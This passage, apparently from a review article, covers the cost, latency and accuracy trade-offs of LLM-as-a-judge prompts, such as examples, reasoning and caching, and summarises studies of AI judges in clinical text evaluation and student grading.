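| Prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
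| Plain | 2,000 | 20 | 2,100 |
| With reasoning | 2,000 | 420 | 4,100 |
| With five examples | 8,000 | 20 | 8,100 |
| With both | 8,000 | 420 | 10,100 |

Reasoning models can cost far more than this, because developers also pay for reasoning they may never see. Google, for instance, includes thinking tokens in its output price. In the study of moral judgments, Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639 reasoning tokens and Claude averaged 33. The plain prompt would cost 15,295 with Qwen3.5's token count and 2,265 with Claude's.

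### Caching the fixed part

A judge usually gets the same instructions and examples with every item. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for this fixed opening and charges less to reuse them. In the example, the opening is 6,800 tokens long. If reading it from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, the prompt with five examples costs 680 + 1,200 + 100 = 1,980. That is less than the plain prompt costs without caching, though some providers can cache the plain prompt's instructions too:

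| Prompt | Nothing cached | Fixed opening cached |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,100 | 1,380 |
| With reasoning | 4,100 | 3,380 |
| With five examples | 8,100 | 1,980 |
| With both | 10,100 | 3,980 |

With caching, the five examples add only 600 to the cost, while reasoning still adds 2,000. Jayarao and colleagues found that seven examples took 8.16 times the computation of the plain prompt, while thinking mode took 1.82 times. Caching would shrink that gap too, because their figure for examples seems to include processing them again for every pair.

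The table leaves out the cost of writing the cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for this on its recent models, as does Anthropic. With this included, the first judgment with five examples would cost 9,800, and the average would be 2,762 over 10 judgments and about 2,060 over 100. Caching saves money by the second judgment if the cache hasn't expired. By default, the cache lasts at least 30 minutes at OpenAI and five minutes at Anthropic, where each use renews it, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Both companies offer longer storage at a higher price for writing the cache.

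Very short prompt openings don't qualify for caching. The minimum is 512 tokens for Anthropic's newest models, 1,024 for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, and 4,096 for several Gemini 3 models. Google's automatic caching doesn't guarantee a saving on every request.

These minimums can make a longer prompt cheaper. At OpenAI, the 800 tokens of instructions are too short to cache. Adding one 1,200-token example brings the opening to 2,000 tokens. Once cached, these are read at a tenth of the price, so they cost as much as 200 uncached tokens. The judgment then costs the equivalent of 1,500 uncached input tokens, compared with 2,100 for the plain prompt. OpenAI describes an LLM judge whose rubric and examples are deliberately just over the minimum, and about 70% of its input tokens came from the cache.

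Retrieving new examples for each item loses most of the saving from caching. A model's calculations for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so the provider can reuse those calculations only up to the first difference between two prompts. Putting the same five examples in a new order also prevents reuse from the first changed position onward. If only the instructions stay the same, the judgment costs 80 + 6,000 + 1,200 + 100 = 7,380. If the developer mistakenly caches the changing examples too, every judgment costs 9,800, because the provider writes caches that no later request can use.

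When many items share a question, grading them together avoids this problem. If the science teacher has 30 answers to the question about summer, the judge can grade them one after another with the same five examples before moving on to the next question. Each judgment would then cost about 2,240, including the cost of writing the cache. The examples would still come from the same question as the answer being graded, which worked well in search engine evaluation.

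### Prices in December 2026

This table shows the cost in dollars of 1,000 judgments, at prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI and Google. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for all of these models. The figures exclude cache writing and storage, and any reasoning beyond the 400 tokens in the example.

| Model (price per million input tokens) | Cached price, share of normal | Plain | Reasoning | Five examples | Five examples, cached |
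|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra ($10) | 10% | 21.00 | 41.00 | 81.00 | 19.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 ($8) | 2.5% | 16.80 | 32.80 | 64.80 | 11.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 ($4) | 5% | 8.40 | 16.40 | 32.40 | 6.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol ($2) | 5% | 4.20 | 8.20 | 16.20 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash ($0.75) | 10% | 1.58 | 3.08 | 6.08 | 1.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna ($0.10) | 10% | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

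The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. With some other models, output costs more relative to input, which makes reasoning more expensive. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the output price is more than eight times the input price.

Many-shot prompts remain expensive even with caching. If cached tokens are billed at 10% of the normal price, a hundred examples of 1,200 tokens each would make one judgment cost as much as 13,380 uncached input tokens. Anthropic also charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached ones. The 82nd graded example would push this prompt over that limit.

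### Delay

Reasoning usually adds more delay than examples do, because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a 20-token verdict takes 0.2 seconds to write, and 400 tokens of reasoning add four seconds. The 2,639 tokens that Qwen3.5 averaged would add about 26 seconds. Examples delay the start of the output, but caching reduces that delay.

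A few seconds matter if the judge has to check an answer before a user sees it. Anthropic sells a fast mode for some models that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. When verdicts aren't needed right away, Anthropic and Google both offer half-price processing for requests submitted in bulk.

Sending many requests at once can also prevent caching from working, because an Anthropic cache becomes available only after the first response begins. A developer can avoid this by sending one request, waiting for the response to start, and then sending the rest.

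### Several criteria in one call

A judge that checks five criteria in five separate calls reads the same item five times. Putting all five criteria in one call avoids this but can make the verdicts less accurate.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026) tested this on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of AI coding sessions averaging 49,400. Two groups of annotators had independently decided whether each piece of work met each criterion, and the researchers rechecked every disagreement. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to criteria the work met and criteria it didn't.

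On the reports, combining criteria in one call changed accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improved it. On the coding sessions, all six judges became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of making several decisions about evidence scattered across a long record.

The exact losses are uncertain because this test used only a fifth of the benchmark. If unmet criteria were as common in that sample as in the full set, the sample had only about 29 for coding, and changing the verdict on one would move the score by nearly two points. But all six judges got worse, so the loss is probably real. It may be smaller for shorter work, since separate requests made little difference on Huynh and colleagues' school essays.

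For long items, caching gives most of the saving from combining the criteria, while still checking each one separately. This table shows the cost of checking five criteria on a 49,400-token coding session, with 800 tokens of instructions and no reasoning. The cached cost includes writing the cache.

| Method | Cost in input tokens |
|---|---|
| Five calls, nothing cached | 251,500 |
| Five calls, instructions and session cached | 83,330 |
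| One call | 50,700 |

For caching to work, the criterion has to come after the session in the prompt, as it does in the coding prompt that Peng and colleagues used. Five cached calls cost about 64% more than one combined call, which seems reasonable for avoiding a loss of 10 points.

### Can a longer prompt make a judge worse?

In an early test, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that longer instructions hurt weaker judges. Eleven language models used reference answers to decide whether answers to trivia questions were correct. Two of the four prompts, at 45 and 58 tokens, only asked for a verdict. A 245-token prompt added guidelines, and a 301-token prompt added both guidelines and examples.

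The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, agreed with people as well or slightly better when the prompts were longer. The other judges agreed with people less as the instructions got longer. Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker models may be unable to follow many instructions at once.

However, the prompts differed in content as well as length, and even the longest was short by current standards. A guideline that a small model misreads could do the same damage in a 60-token prompt. Peng and colleagues show how much a few words can matter. They added a short instruction either to accept equivalent wording (flexible) or to pass a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely (strict). The table shows the effect on coding sessions, in points of balanced accuracy:

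| Judge | Full benchmark, default prompt | Change with flexible instruction | Change with strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The strict instruction made the prompt only slightly longer, but it helped the two weakest judges a great deal, while Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, which fits the two weakest judges but not Kimi K2.6. These changes come from the small sample, so some of them may be noise.

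Other 2026 results don't show that length itself is harmful. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt helped on toxicity. In Otero and Parapar's study, whether many long examples hurt the small judge depended on the examples' labels. A researcher could isolate the effect of length by comparing a detailed prompt with a short one padded to the same length with neutral text.

### A longer prompt or a stronger model?

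Instead of adding to the prompt, a developer could spend the money on a stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a plain prompt, 1,000 judgments by Opus cost $8.40, about the same as Sonnet with 400 tokens of reasoning ($8.20) and about half as much as Sonnet with five uncached examples ($16.20). If Sonnet's examples are cached, though, they cost only $3.28.

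Moving from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet raises the cost much more. Haiku with reasoning and five uncached examples costs $1.01 per 1,000 judgments, less than a quarter of what Sonnet costs with a plain prompt. So it makes sense to try reasoning and examples on the smallest model before paying 20 times as much per token.

A stronger model may not bring a large gain either. In Peng and colleagues' main results, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7, from DeepSeek V4 Flash to Pro, or from GPT-OSS-20B to 120B raised balanced accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points on reports and 2.0 to 4.8 points on coding sessions. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters did slightly worse on reports than the one with 27 billion.

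Another option is to ask the same model for several verdicts and take the majority. Peng and colleagues found that this improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. Without caching, three plain verdicts use 6,300 input tokens, fewer than one verdict with five examples. But voting doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

A stronger model is most worth paying for when the judge lacks ability, such as when it misses calculation errors, and less so when the prompt leaves out the experts' standards.

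A developer who only needs a rough ranking of models may not need an expensive judge. In the trivia experiment, Mistral 7B often disagreed with people about individual answers, but its ranking of the nine models that answered the questions correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response reached 0.99. These models were fairly easy to rank, however, because they ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

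For small jobs, people's time costs far more than tokens. Peng and colleagues estimate that their 2,458 labels took about 500 hours of skilled work, worth about $24,500 at a US reference rate, or roughly $10 per label. At that rate, 100 held-out labels would cost $1,000, which would pay for more than 60,000 judgments by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with five uncached examples. A developer with only a few thousand items to judge can therefore choose the prompt and model that agree best with the experts and largely ignore token prices.

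## What has been found in medicine?

Few medical studies of LLM judges test graded examples or reasoning directly, and the results of those that do conflict. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 12 of 49 studies used graded examples, with one to 12 examples each.

Agreement with experts also varies so much between medical tasks that the variation can hide the effect of a prompt. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found 13 studies that correlated judges' scores with those of experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one aspect of psychosocial safety, while GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on counselling responses. Measured agreement also depends on which expert verdict is used. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts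 on only 51%.

### Scoring summaries of patient records

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared several prompts against the same physician ratings. The study was later published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges*. Language models had summarized the notes from three to five earlier visits for a doctor about to see the patient. Seven physicians rated 200 of these summaries, though not every physician rated all of them.

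They used an instrument that scores summaries from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organization and synthesis (whether the summary combines the facts into a clinical picture). The ninth item is a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language.

The researchers kept 40 summaries for testing and drew examples at random from the other 160. Each judge's prompt included the patient's notes, the summary, the rubric and the specialty of the doctor who would read the summary. They tried one, three and five examples and kept the number that worked best for each model. They then compared the median score from seven runs with the physicians' median score.

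This table shows agreement without and with examples. Gwet's AC2 is another chance-corrected measure for ordered scores, and it is less affected than kappa when one score is very common.

| Judge | Examples | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5 | 0.803 → 0.818 | 0.665 → 0.677 | 0.814 → 0.826 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.730 → 0.698 | 0.574 → 0.532 | 0.771 → 0.809 |
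| Mixtral 8x22B | 1 | 0.733 → 0.698 | 0.429 → 0.384 | 0.763 → 0.761 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.332 → 0.004 | 0.151 → −0.646 | 0.377 → 0.143 |

Four other models were tested only with the zero-shot prompt. DeepSeek-R1 reached an ICC of 0.762, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs reached 0.721. Phi 3.5 MoE and a small Llama model trained on R1's outputs scored below 0.19.

A later review, *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), reports that examples made GPT-4o and other models worse. Their ICCs did fall, but the evidence for GPT-4o is weak because its 95% confidence intervals with and without examples overlap almost entirely, and its AC2 rose. The gain for o3-mini is just as uncertain.

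Only the small Llama model clearly got worse. After seeing one example, it typically scored summaries three points lower than the physicians did on a five-point scale. It may have copied low scores from the example, or the prompt may have been too long for it to process well, since the notes, summary and instructions came to about 9,000 tokens without any examples.

Croxford and colleagues also tried panels of models that discussed each summary before agreeing on scores. Of the four panels they tested both with and without examples, one had a higher ICC with examples and three had a lower one. These results come from single runs, so they are weak evidence.

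With five examples, o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per evaluation, compared with 16 seconds and 2 cents without examples. The examples more than doubled the cost and raised ICC by 0.015. A physician took about 10 minutes per evaluation, which the researchers priced at $50, so o3-mini was far cheaper with or without examples.

Croxford and colleagues built reasoning into their prompt and never tested a version without it, so their study does not show whether chain-of-thought prompts help. Genovese and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that such prompts improve agreement.

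### What the ICC of 0.818 leaves out

An ICC of 0.818 sounds close to the 0.867 that physicians reached in an earlier validation of the instrument. However, Croxford and colleagues used a version of the ICC that describes the reliability of an average, here apparently the average of the judge's median and the physicians' median. The agreement between the two medians is lower. For two sets of scores, the conversion is

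ICC(single) = ICC(average) / [2 − ICC(average)]

which gives 0.69 for o3-mini. That is close to its alpha of 0.677.

Their ICC is also unaffected by a constant offset. Mixtral typically scored one point too high, yet its zero-shot ICC matched GPT-4o's. Alpha, which is lowered by such an offset, was 0.43 for Mixtral and 0.57 for GPT-4o. Even for o3-mini, whose median difference from the physicians was zero, at least a quarter of scores were a point or more too high, and adding examples did not change this.

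Pooling the nine qualities can raise the figure further. Suppose physicians give every summary a 4 or 5 for organization and a 1 or 2 for synthesis, each equally often. A judge that picks at random between 4 and 5 for organization and between 1 and 2 for synthesis can't tell a good summary from a bad one on either quality. But its pooled scores would correlate at 0.90 with the physicians', and the averaged ICC would be 0.95, because the judge scores organization higher than synthesis, as the physicians do.

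The confidence interval for o3-mini, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as wide as 300 independent pairs of scores would give. But the test set had only 40 summaries, and scores for the same summary are related. If each summary counted once, the interval would be roughly 0.66 to 0.90, which is far too wide to detect a change of 0.015.

Croxford and colleagues also replaced the physicians with o3-mini, one at a time, and found no significant change in the panel's ICC. This is reassuring but not a strict test, because six of the seven raters stayed the same each time.

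### Examples and rules in a German hospital

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They tested six models with downloadable weights, from 24 to 235 billion parameters, on German texts from a university hospital:

| Material | The judge's task | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven qualities from 1 to 5 | 3 or 4 clinicians |
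| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score eight qualities from 1 to 5 and answer two yes-or-no questions | At least 4 experts |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model | Pick the better one on five criteria | 4 clinicians |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Decide whether the section contains a clinical error | 2 oncologists |

The baseline prompt used the wording the human raters had seen on their screens. A second prompt added detailed rules from the codebook used to train those raters, and a third added example judgments. The fourth configuration, which took a majority vote among three models, brought no clear benefit.

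The effects of the rules and the examples depended on the judging format:

| Format | Adding examples | Adding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Error fell significantly for three judges and rose slightly for one | Error rose for all six |
| Pairs | Accuracy rose for all six, by up to 14.2 points | Accuracy rose by 9.6 points for one judge and fell by 2.9 to 7.0 for three |
| Error detection | Recall changed by between −14.8 and +16.7 points | Recall rose by 7.5 to 10.2 points for four judges and fell by 9.8 for one |

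Recall is the share of the errors the oncologists marked that the judge also found. Examples helped fairly consistently with scores and pairs, since a lower error and a higher accuracy are both improvements. Pakull and colleagues write instead that the effect of examples reversed between scores and the other formats. The effect of the rules reversed more clearly, since they made every judge worse at scoring and most judges better at finding errors.

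No prompt improved any model's performance on all three formats. Examples made three judges (gpt-oss-120b, Magistral Small and the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B) better at both scoring and comparing pairs, so examples can't also have improved their recall. A prompt that a hospital validates on quality scores may not work for catching dangerous mistakes.

Pakull and colleagues suggest that the rules replaced the meaning a model already attached to words such as "succinct", while examples only refined it. They did not test this, and other medical studies have found that guidelines help. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o scored answers to medical questions from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 after the researchers added expert-graded examples, and to 0.62 after they added scoring guidelines. But the study had only 94 sets of answers and compared GPT-4o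 with a single reviewer. The researchers also refined the prompt step by step, so some of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to those answers.

### Two versions of the same model

Reasoning models did best in Croxford and colleagues' study. In one case, GPT-4o gave a summary a 5 for synthesis, citing how well it grouped the medical themes. The reasoning model o3-mini gave it a 2, the same as the physicians' median, because the summary listed loosely grouped facts without showing which problem was urgent.

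However, o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning. In the same study's comparison of two more similar models, the small Llama model trained on R1's reasoning had a lower ICC (0.183) than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B (0.332). The researchers limited the reasoning model to 1,000 tokens of output, which may have cut its reasoning short.

Pakull and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3 235B, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. With the rules in the prompt, the results were:

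| Measure | Non-reasoning version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on report summaries, in points | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Recall of clinical errors | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The non-reasoning version also had the lower error on report summaries with the other two prompts, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the rules. But the rules hurt the reasoning version's scores more than any other judge's. They seem to have especially hurt its scores for thoroughness, where its average error was 1.67 points, compared with 0.86 for the non-reasoning version. That difference accounts for about two fifths of the gap in the table.

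The difference in recall also needs caution, because the non-reasoning version caught more errors partly by flagging more sections, including many the oncologists considered fine. With the rules, it had the highest recall of any judge but the lowest chance-corrected agreement, at 0.52. The reasoning version was more often right when it flagged something. For a safety check, missing 38% of serious errors is still much worse than missing 10%, unless false alarms take up so much of the clinicians' time that they stop reading the alerts.

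Reasoning did help with the yes-or-no questions about stigmatizing language, but it made no significant difference on pairs. So thinking mode, which helped small judges on maths and code, did not help with most of these clinical judgments.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Two medical studies differ less in their findings about LLM judges than their conclusions suggest. Croxford and colleagues conclude that their best judge is about as reliable as expert physicians, while Pakull and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not a safe substitute for experts in evaluating German clinical texts.

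Both papers report Gwet's AC2 for quality scores, and the values overlap, at 0.83 for o3-mini with examples and between 0.62 and 0.87 for the German judges on report summaries. The calculations may differ in detail, but these values don't indicate that the German judges were much worse. Pakull and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion mainly because they also looked at errors on each quality and at the decisions that would change.

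For instance, they replaced the expert panel with gpt-oss-120b, using the prompt with examples. The judge gave a different score from the panel in 57.2% of cases. Most of the differences on any one quality went in the same direction:

| Quality | Judge's average deviation, report summaries | Judge's average deviation, nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
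| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge also overrated the succinctness of report summaries by 1.31 points. A pooled average hides such errors because overrating and underrating partly cancel out. The example judgments in the prompt did not remove these errors. A fixed correction for each quality would not always work, since the judge overrated usefulness in one set of texts and underrated it in the other.

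The figure of 57.2% may overstate the problem, because a difference of one point counts as a changed score. Another expert would also have differed from the panel on some items, but the paper does not report how often. Its comparison of average errors is more informative. Every judge had a significantly larger error than the human level of 0.53 points on report summaries, while most were statistically indistinguishable from the human level of 0.82 on nursing summaries. The experts agreed more closely on the reports, which made the standard harder to meet.

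The choice of models probably also matters. Pakull and colleagues excluded closed models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. They therefore did not test o3-mini or any newer closed model, and could not tell whether a stronger judge would have met the human standard.

Language is another possible cause, but neither study tested the same judge on equivalent English and German texts. The tasks also differed, as Croxford and colleagues studied only summaries, while some of the German audit's worst results came from comparing discharge summaries. The judge picked a different winner from the experts in 41.7% of those comparisons, though with only 35 pairs, the confidence interval is 27% to 58%.

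### Judging whole answers or single sentences

More detailed instructions can also change what experts agree on. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B to 100 real patient questions, giving 300 question-answer pairs. Six physicians rated the answers, three per answer, on whether each was correct, was relevant and explained the risks.

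The physicians rated answers as a whole (coarse) and also sentence by sentence (fine). This table shows agreement among them on a three-point scale, using Randolph's kappa, which assumes that all categories are equally likely by chance:

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Explains the risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can often check a single sentence for factual mistakes, but needs to read the whole answer to judge whether that sentence is relevant or to notice that a warning is missing.

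Bologna and colleagues then gave GPT-4o slightly adapted versions of both codebooks. On the three-point scale, the sentence-level version brought GPT-4o's ratings closer to the physicians' on correctness and risks but further from them on relevance. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict per answer, agreement fell on all three qualities. Splitting an answer into sentences is worth trying for factual checks, but it does not make a judge better in general.

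GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement on correctness is a weak test here because nearly all the answers were right. If 93% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer gets a Randolph's kappa of about 0.90 on a three-point scale.

### Better judgment or a different cutoff?

An addition to the prompt can raise a judge's apparent accuracy just by making the judge stricter. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* on a patient-safety task in which the judge had to find medical answers that leave out important information.

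They used two collections. In MedExpert, clinicians had recorded the omissions in 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and 34% of the answers were incomplete. The other collection was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, and 77% of them counted as incomplete. The HealthBench labels are less direct, because clinicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them.

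The longer prompt added three or ten graded examples, a four-step chain of thought and an instruction to look actively for missing information. The table shows F1 for spotting incomplete answers and AUC, each with the plain prompt first and the longer prompt second. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, counting ties as half, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

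| Judge and scale | MedExpert, F1 | MedExpert, AUC | HealthBench, F1 | HealthBench, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, three points | 0.00 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.07 → 0.61 | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five points | 0.23 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.42 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three points | 0.45 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five points | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.76 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
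| Flagging every answer | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

F1 rose sharply for Llama, but AUC changed much less. With the plain prompt, Llama called almost every answer complete, and the longer prompt mostly made it flag more answers as incomplete. A high F1 means little here, because a judge that flagged every answer would match or beat nearly all the real judges. Its F1 is in the last row, calculated from the share of incomplete answers.

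AUC rose by 0.10 for Llama with the three-point scale on HealthBench and fell by 0.06 for GPT-5 Mini, so DeLucia and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as flat in every case. On MedExpert, where clinicians rated the answers themselves, no judge got an AUC above 0.56 with any prompt. Because the examples, the reasoning steps and the instruction were added together, the experiment can't show which one changed the cutoff.

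Even when the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on pre-eclampsia.

### Newer judges and physicians' scores

Graded examples also gave mixed results in a larger collection of physicians' scores. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, assembled 9,217 scores from seven studies of medical reasoning. Adding five physician-scored examples to the prompt brought Qwen3 32B's scores closer to the physicians' on some tasks but not on others. On one set of diagnostic cases, agreement fell from 76% to 67%. Training the same model on examples from the same pool improved agreement on all five tasks tested, by 4 to 15 percentage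 points. This suggests that the examples held useful information that the model did not use when they were only in its prompt.

Stronger models given only the published rubric sometimes agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, and sometimes far less often. On diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, physicians agreed with one another on 67% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them on 68%, but GPT-5 agreed on only 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on only 28%. Those two models gave lower scores, averaging 59% and 57% of the maximum, while physicians averaged 74%.

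Examples could plausibly correct such strictness, but Buckley and colleagues tried them only with Qwen3 32B. Examples seem less likely to fix a judge that favors its own work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, and its rankings of AI tools correlated negatively with those of clinical specialists (−0.20). Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.47 with the same zero-shot prompt, so switching judges on that task would help more than adding examples did in most of these studies.

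## What has been found in grading student work?

Student grading is a good test of an LLM judge because schools and exam boards already publish rubrics, train their markers and check how closely the markers agree. In experiments, graded examples have raised the judge's agreement with human markers a lot on some questions and lowered it on others. Examples ought to help more consistently, because marked answers to the same question usually exist and markers often follow conventions that the rubric leaves out.

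### Ten short-answer questions

Many researchers test their models on the same ten questions, five on science and five on reading, from a 2012 scoring competition. Each question comes with more than 1,000 marked answers for training. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) pooled 890 results on these questions from eight studies. Each result is the quadratic weighted kappa between human scores and one model's scores on one question.

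Some of the researchers had fine-tuned their models, which means training them further on marked answers. Others had only written a prompt.

| Method | Median weighted kappa in each study |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.69, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 |
| Prompting only | 0.45, 0.63 |
| Some of each | 0.61, 0.72 |

The main figure in Hardy's paper is a shortfall of 0.37 for decoders compared with encoders. Decoders, such as GPT and Llama, write text one token at a time. Encoders, such as BERT, read a whole answer in both directions, and researchers mostly use them to sort text into categories. All the encoders in the data seem to have been fine-tuned, while most of the decoders were only prompted, so it is hard to separate the effect of model type from that of fine-tuning. The 0.37 is also on a transformed scale. On the ordinary scale, the same effect would lower a kappa of 0.74 to about 0.51. Hardy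 advises readers to trust only the direction of such estimates.

The models in the meta-analysis are also old. The newest is GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, and nearly three quarters of the results from prompting alone come from one study, whose models include GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Hardy discarded that study's results for one question because they looked random. The meta-analysis shows that prompting worked badly with older models, but it is weak evidence about current ones.

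The same applies to a 2024 study by Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann, which Hardy cites as finding that more labelled examples improved none of the GPT models and made many of them worse. Another 2024 study found that examples did help with short answers, so the evidence was mixed even for models of that age.

One of the ten questions asked pupils to name a character trait of a girl in a story and support it with a detail. Human markers agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97), while the best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 0.50. Hardy found that the prompted models often accepted an emotion ("frustrated") or an action ("helping") as a trait. Hardy reports that more detailed instructions, the full story and a request for reasoning changed little, but gives no figures. A graded example that names an emotion and gets no credit might make the distinction clearer.

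Marked answers can also be useful outside the prompt. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, had a language model list up to 15 points that pupils made in answers to a question. A model then checked whether each answer contained each point fully, partly or not at all, and a simple statistical model learned from the human scores how much each point should count. On the same ten questions, this method came within 0.06 of the best system's weighted kappa on average. The language model could therefore find the relevant content well enough when human scores determined how much it counted. However, the method used far more marked answers than a few-shot prompt contains.

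Newer models can do reasonably well without fine-tuning. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.64 with a human marker when it was given the syllabus and asked directly for a mark. A pipeline that split the marking into steps agreed less with the marker. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three recent models diagnosed pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring conversations. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.52 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.59 with each other before they discussed their differences. Gemini 3.6 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting also scored 0.59 against the consensus, so neither a newer model nor more reasoning improved agreement.

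### Partly correct answers

Average agreement may not show where a judge goes wrong. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two biology questions that 152 Israeli high-school students had answered in Hebrew. One was about why carbon monoxide from cigarettes makes exercise harder. An expert marked each of the rubric's ten points as present or absent in each answer.

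GPT-4o judged one point at a time, with between two and ten marked examples. Half of the examples contained the point and half didn't. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had ten examples. The researchers also fine-tuned an encoder on 669 students' answers. This table shows how many of the ten points each rater marked differently from the expert on the smoking question:

| Points in the answer | Second expert | Fine-tuned encoder | GPT-4o, 2 examples | GPT-4o, 10 examples | GPT-5.2, 10 examples |
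|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Five | 0.12 | 1.12 | 3.50 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| All ten | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average over all score levels | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.66 |

More examples helped GPT-4o mainly with partly correct answers. Even with ten examples, it marked more than two points wrongly on an answer that contained five. The second expert had no such trouble with partly correct answers, so they weren't inherently ambiguous. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues didn't test a prompt without examples, so the effect of the first two examples is unknown.

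The researchers chose the examples at random and suggest trying more partly correct answers. That seems sensible, since the model already did well on answers at both ends of the scale.

They also propose letting the judge grade the clearly right and clearly wrong answers and sending the rest to a teacher. But whether a teacher sees an answer would then depend on the judge's own score. If the judge wrongly credits three missing points in an answer that deserves a 7, the answer gets a 10 and skips the check. A teacher would still need to look at a sample of the top and bottom scores.

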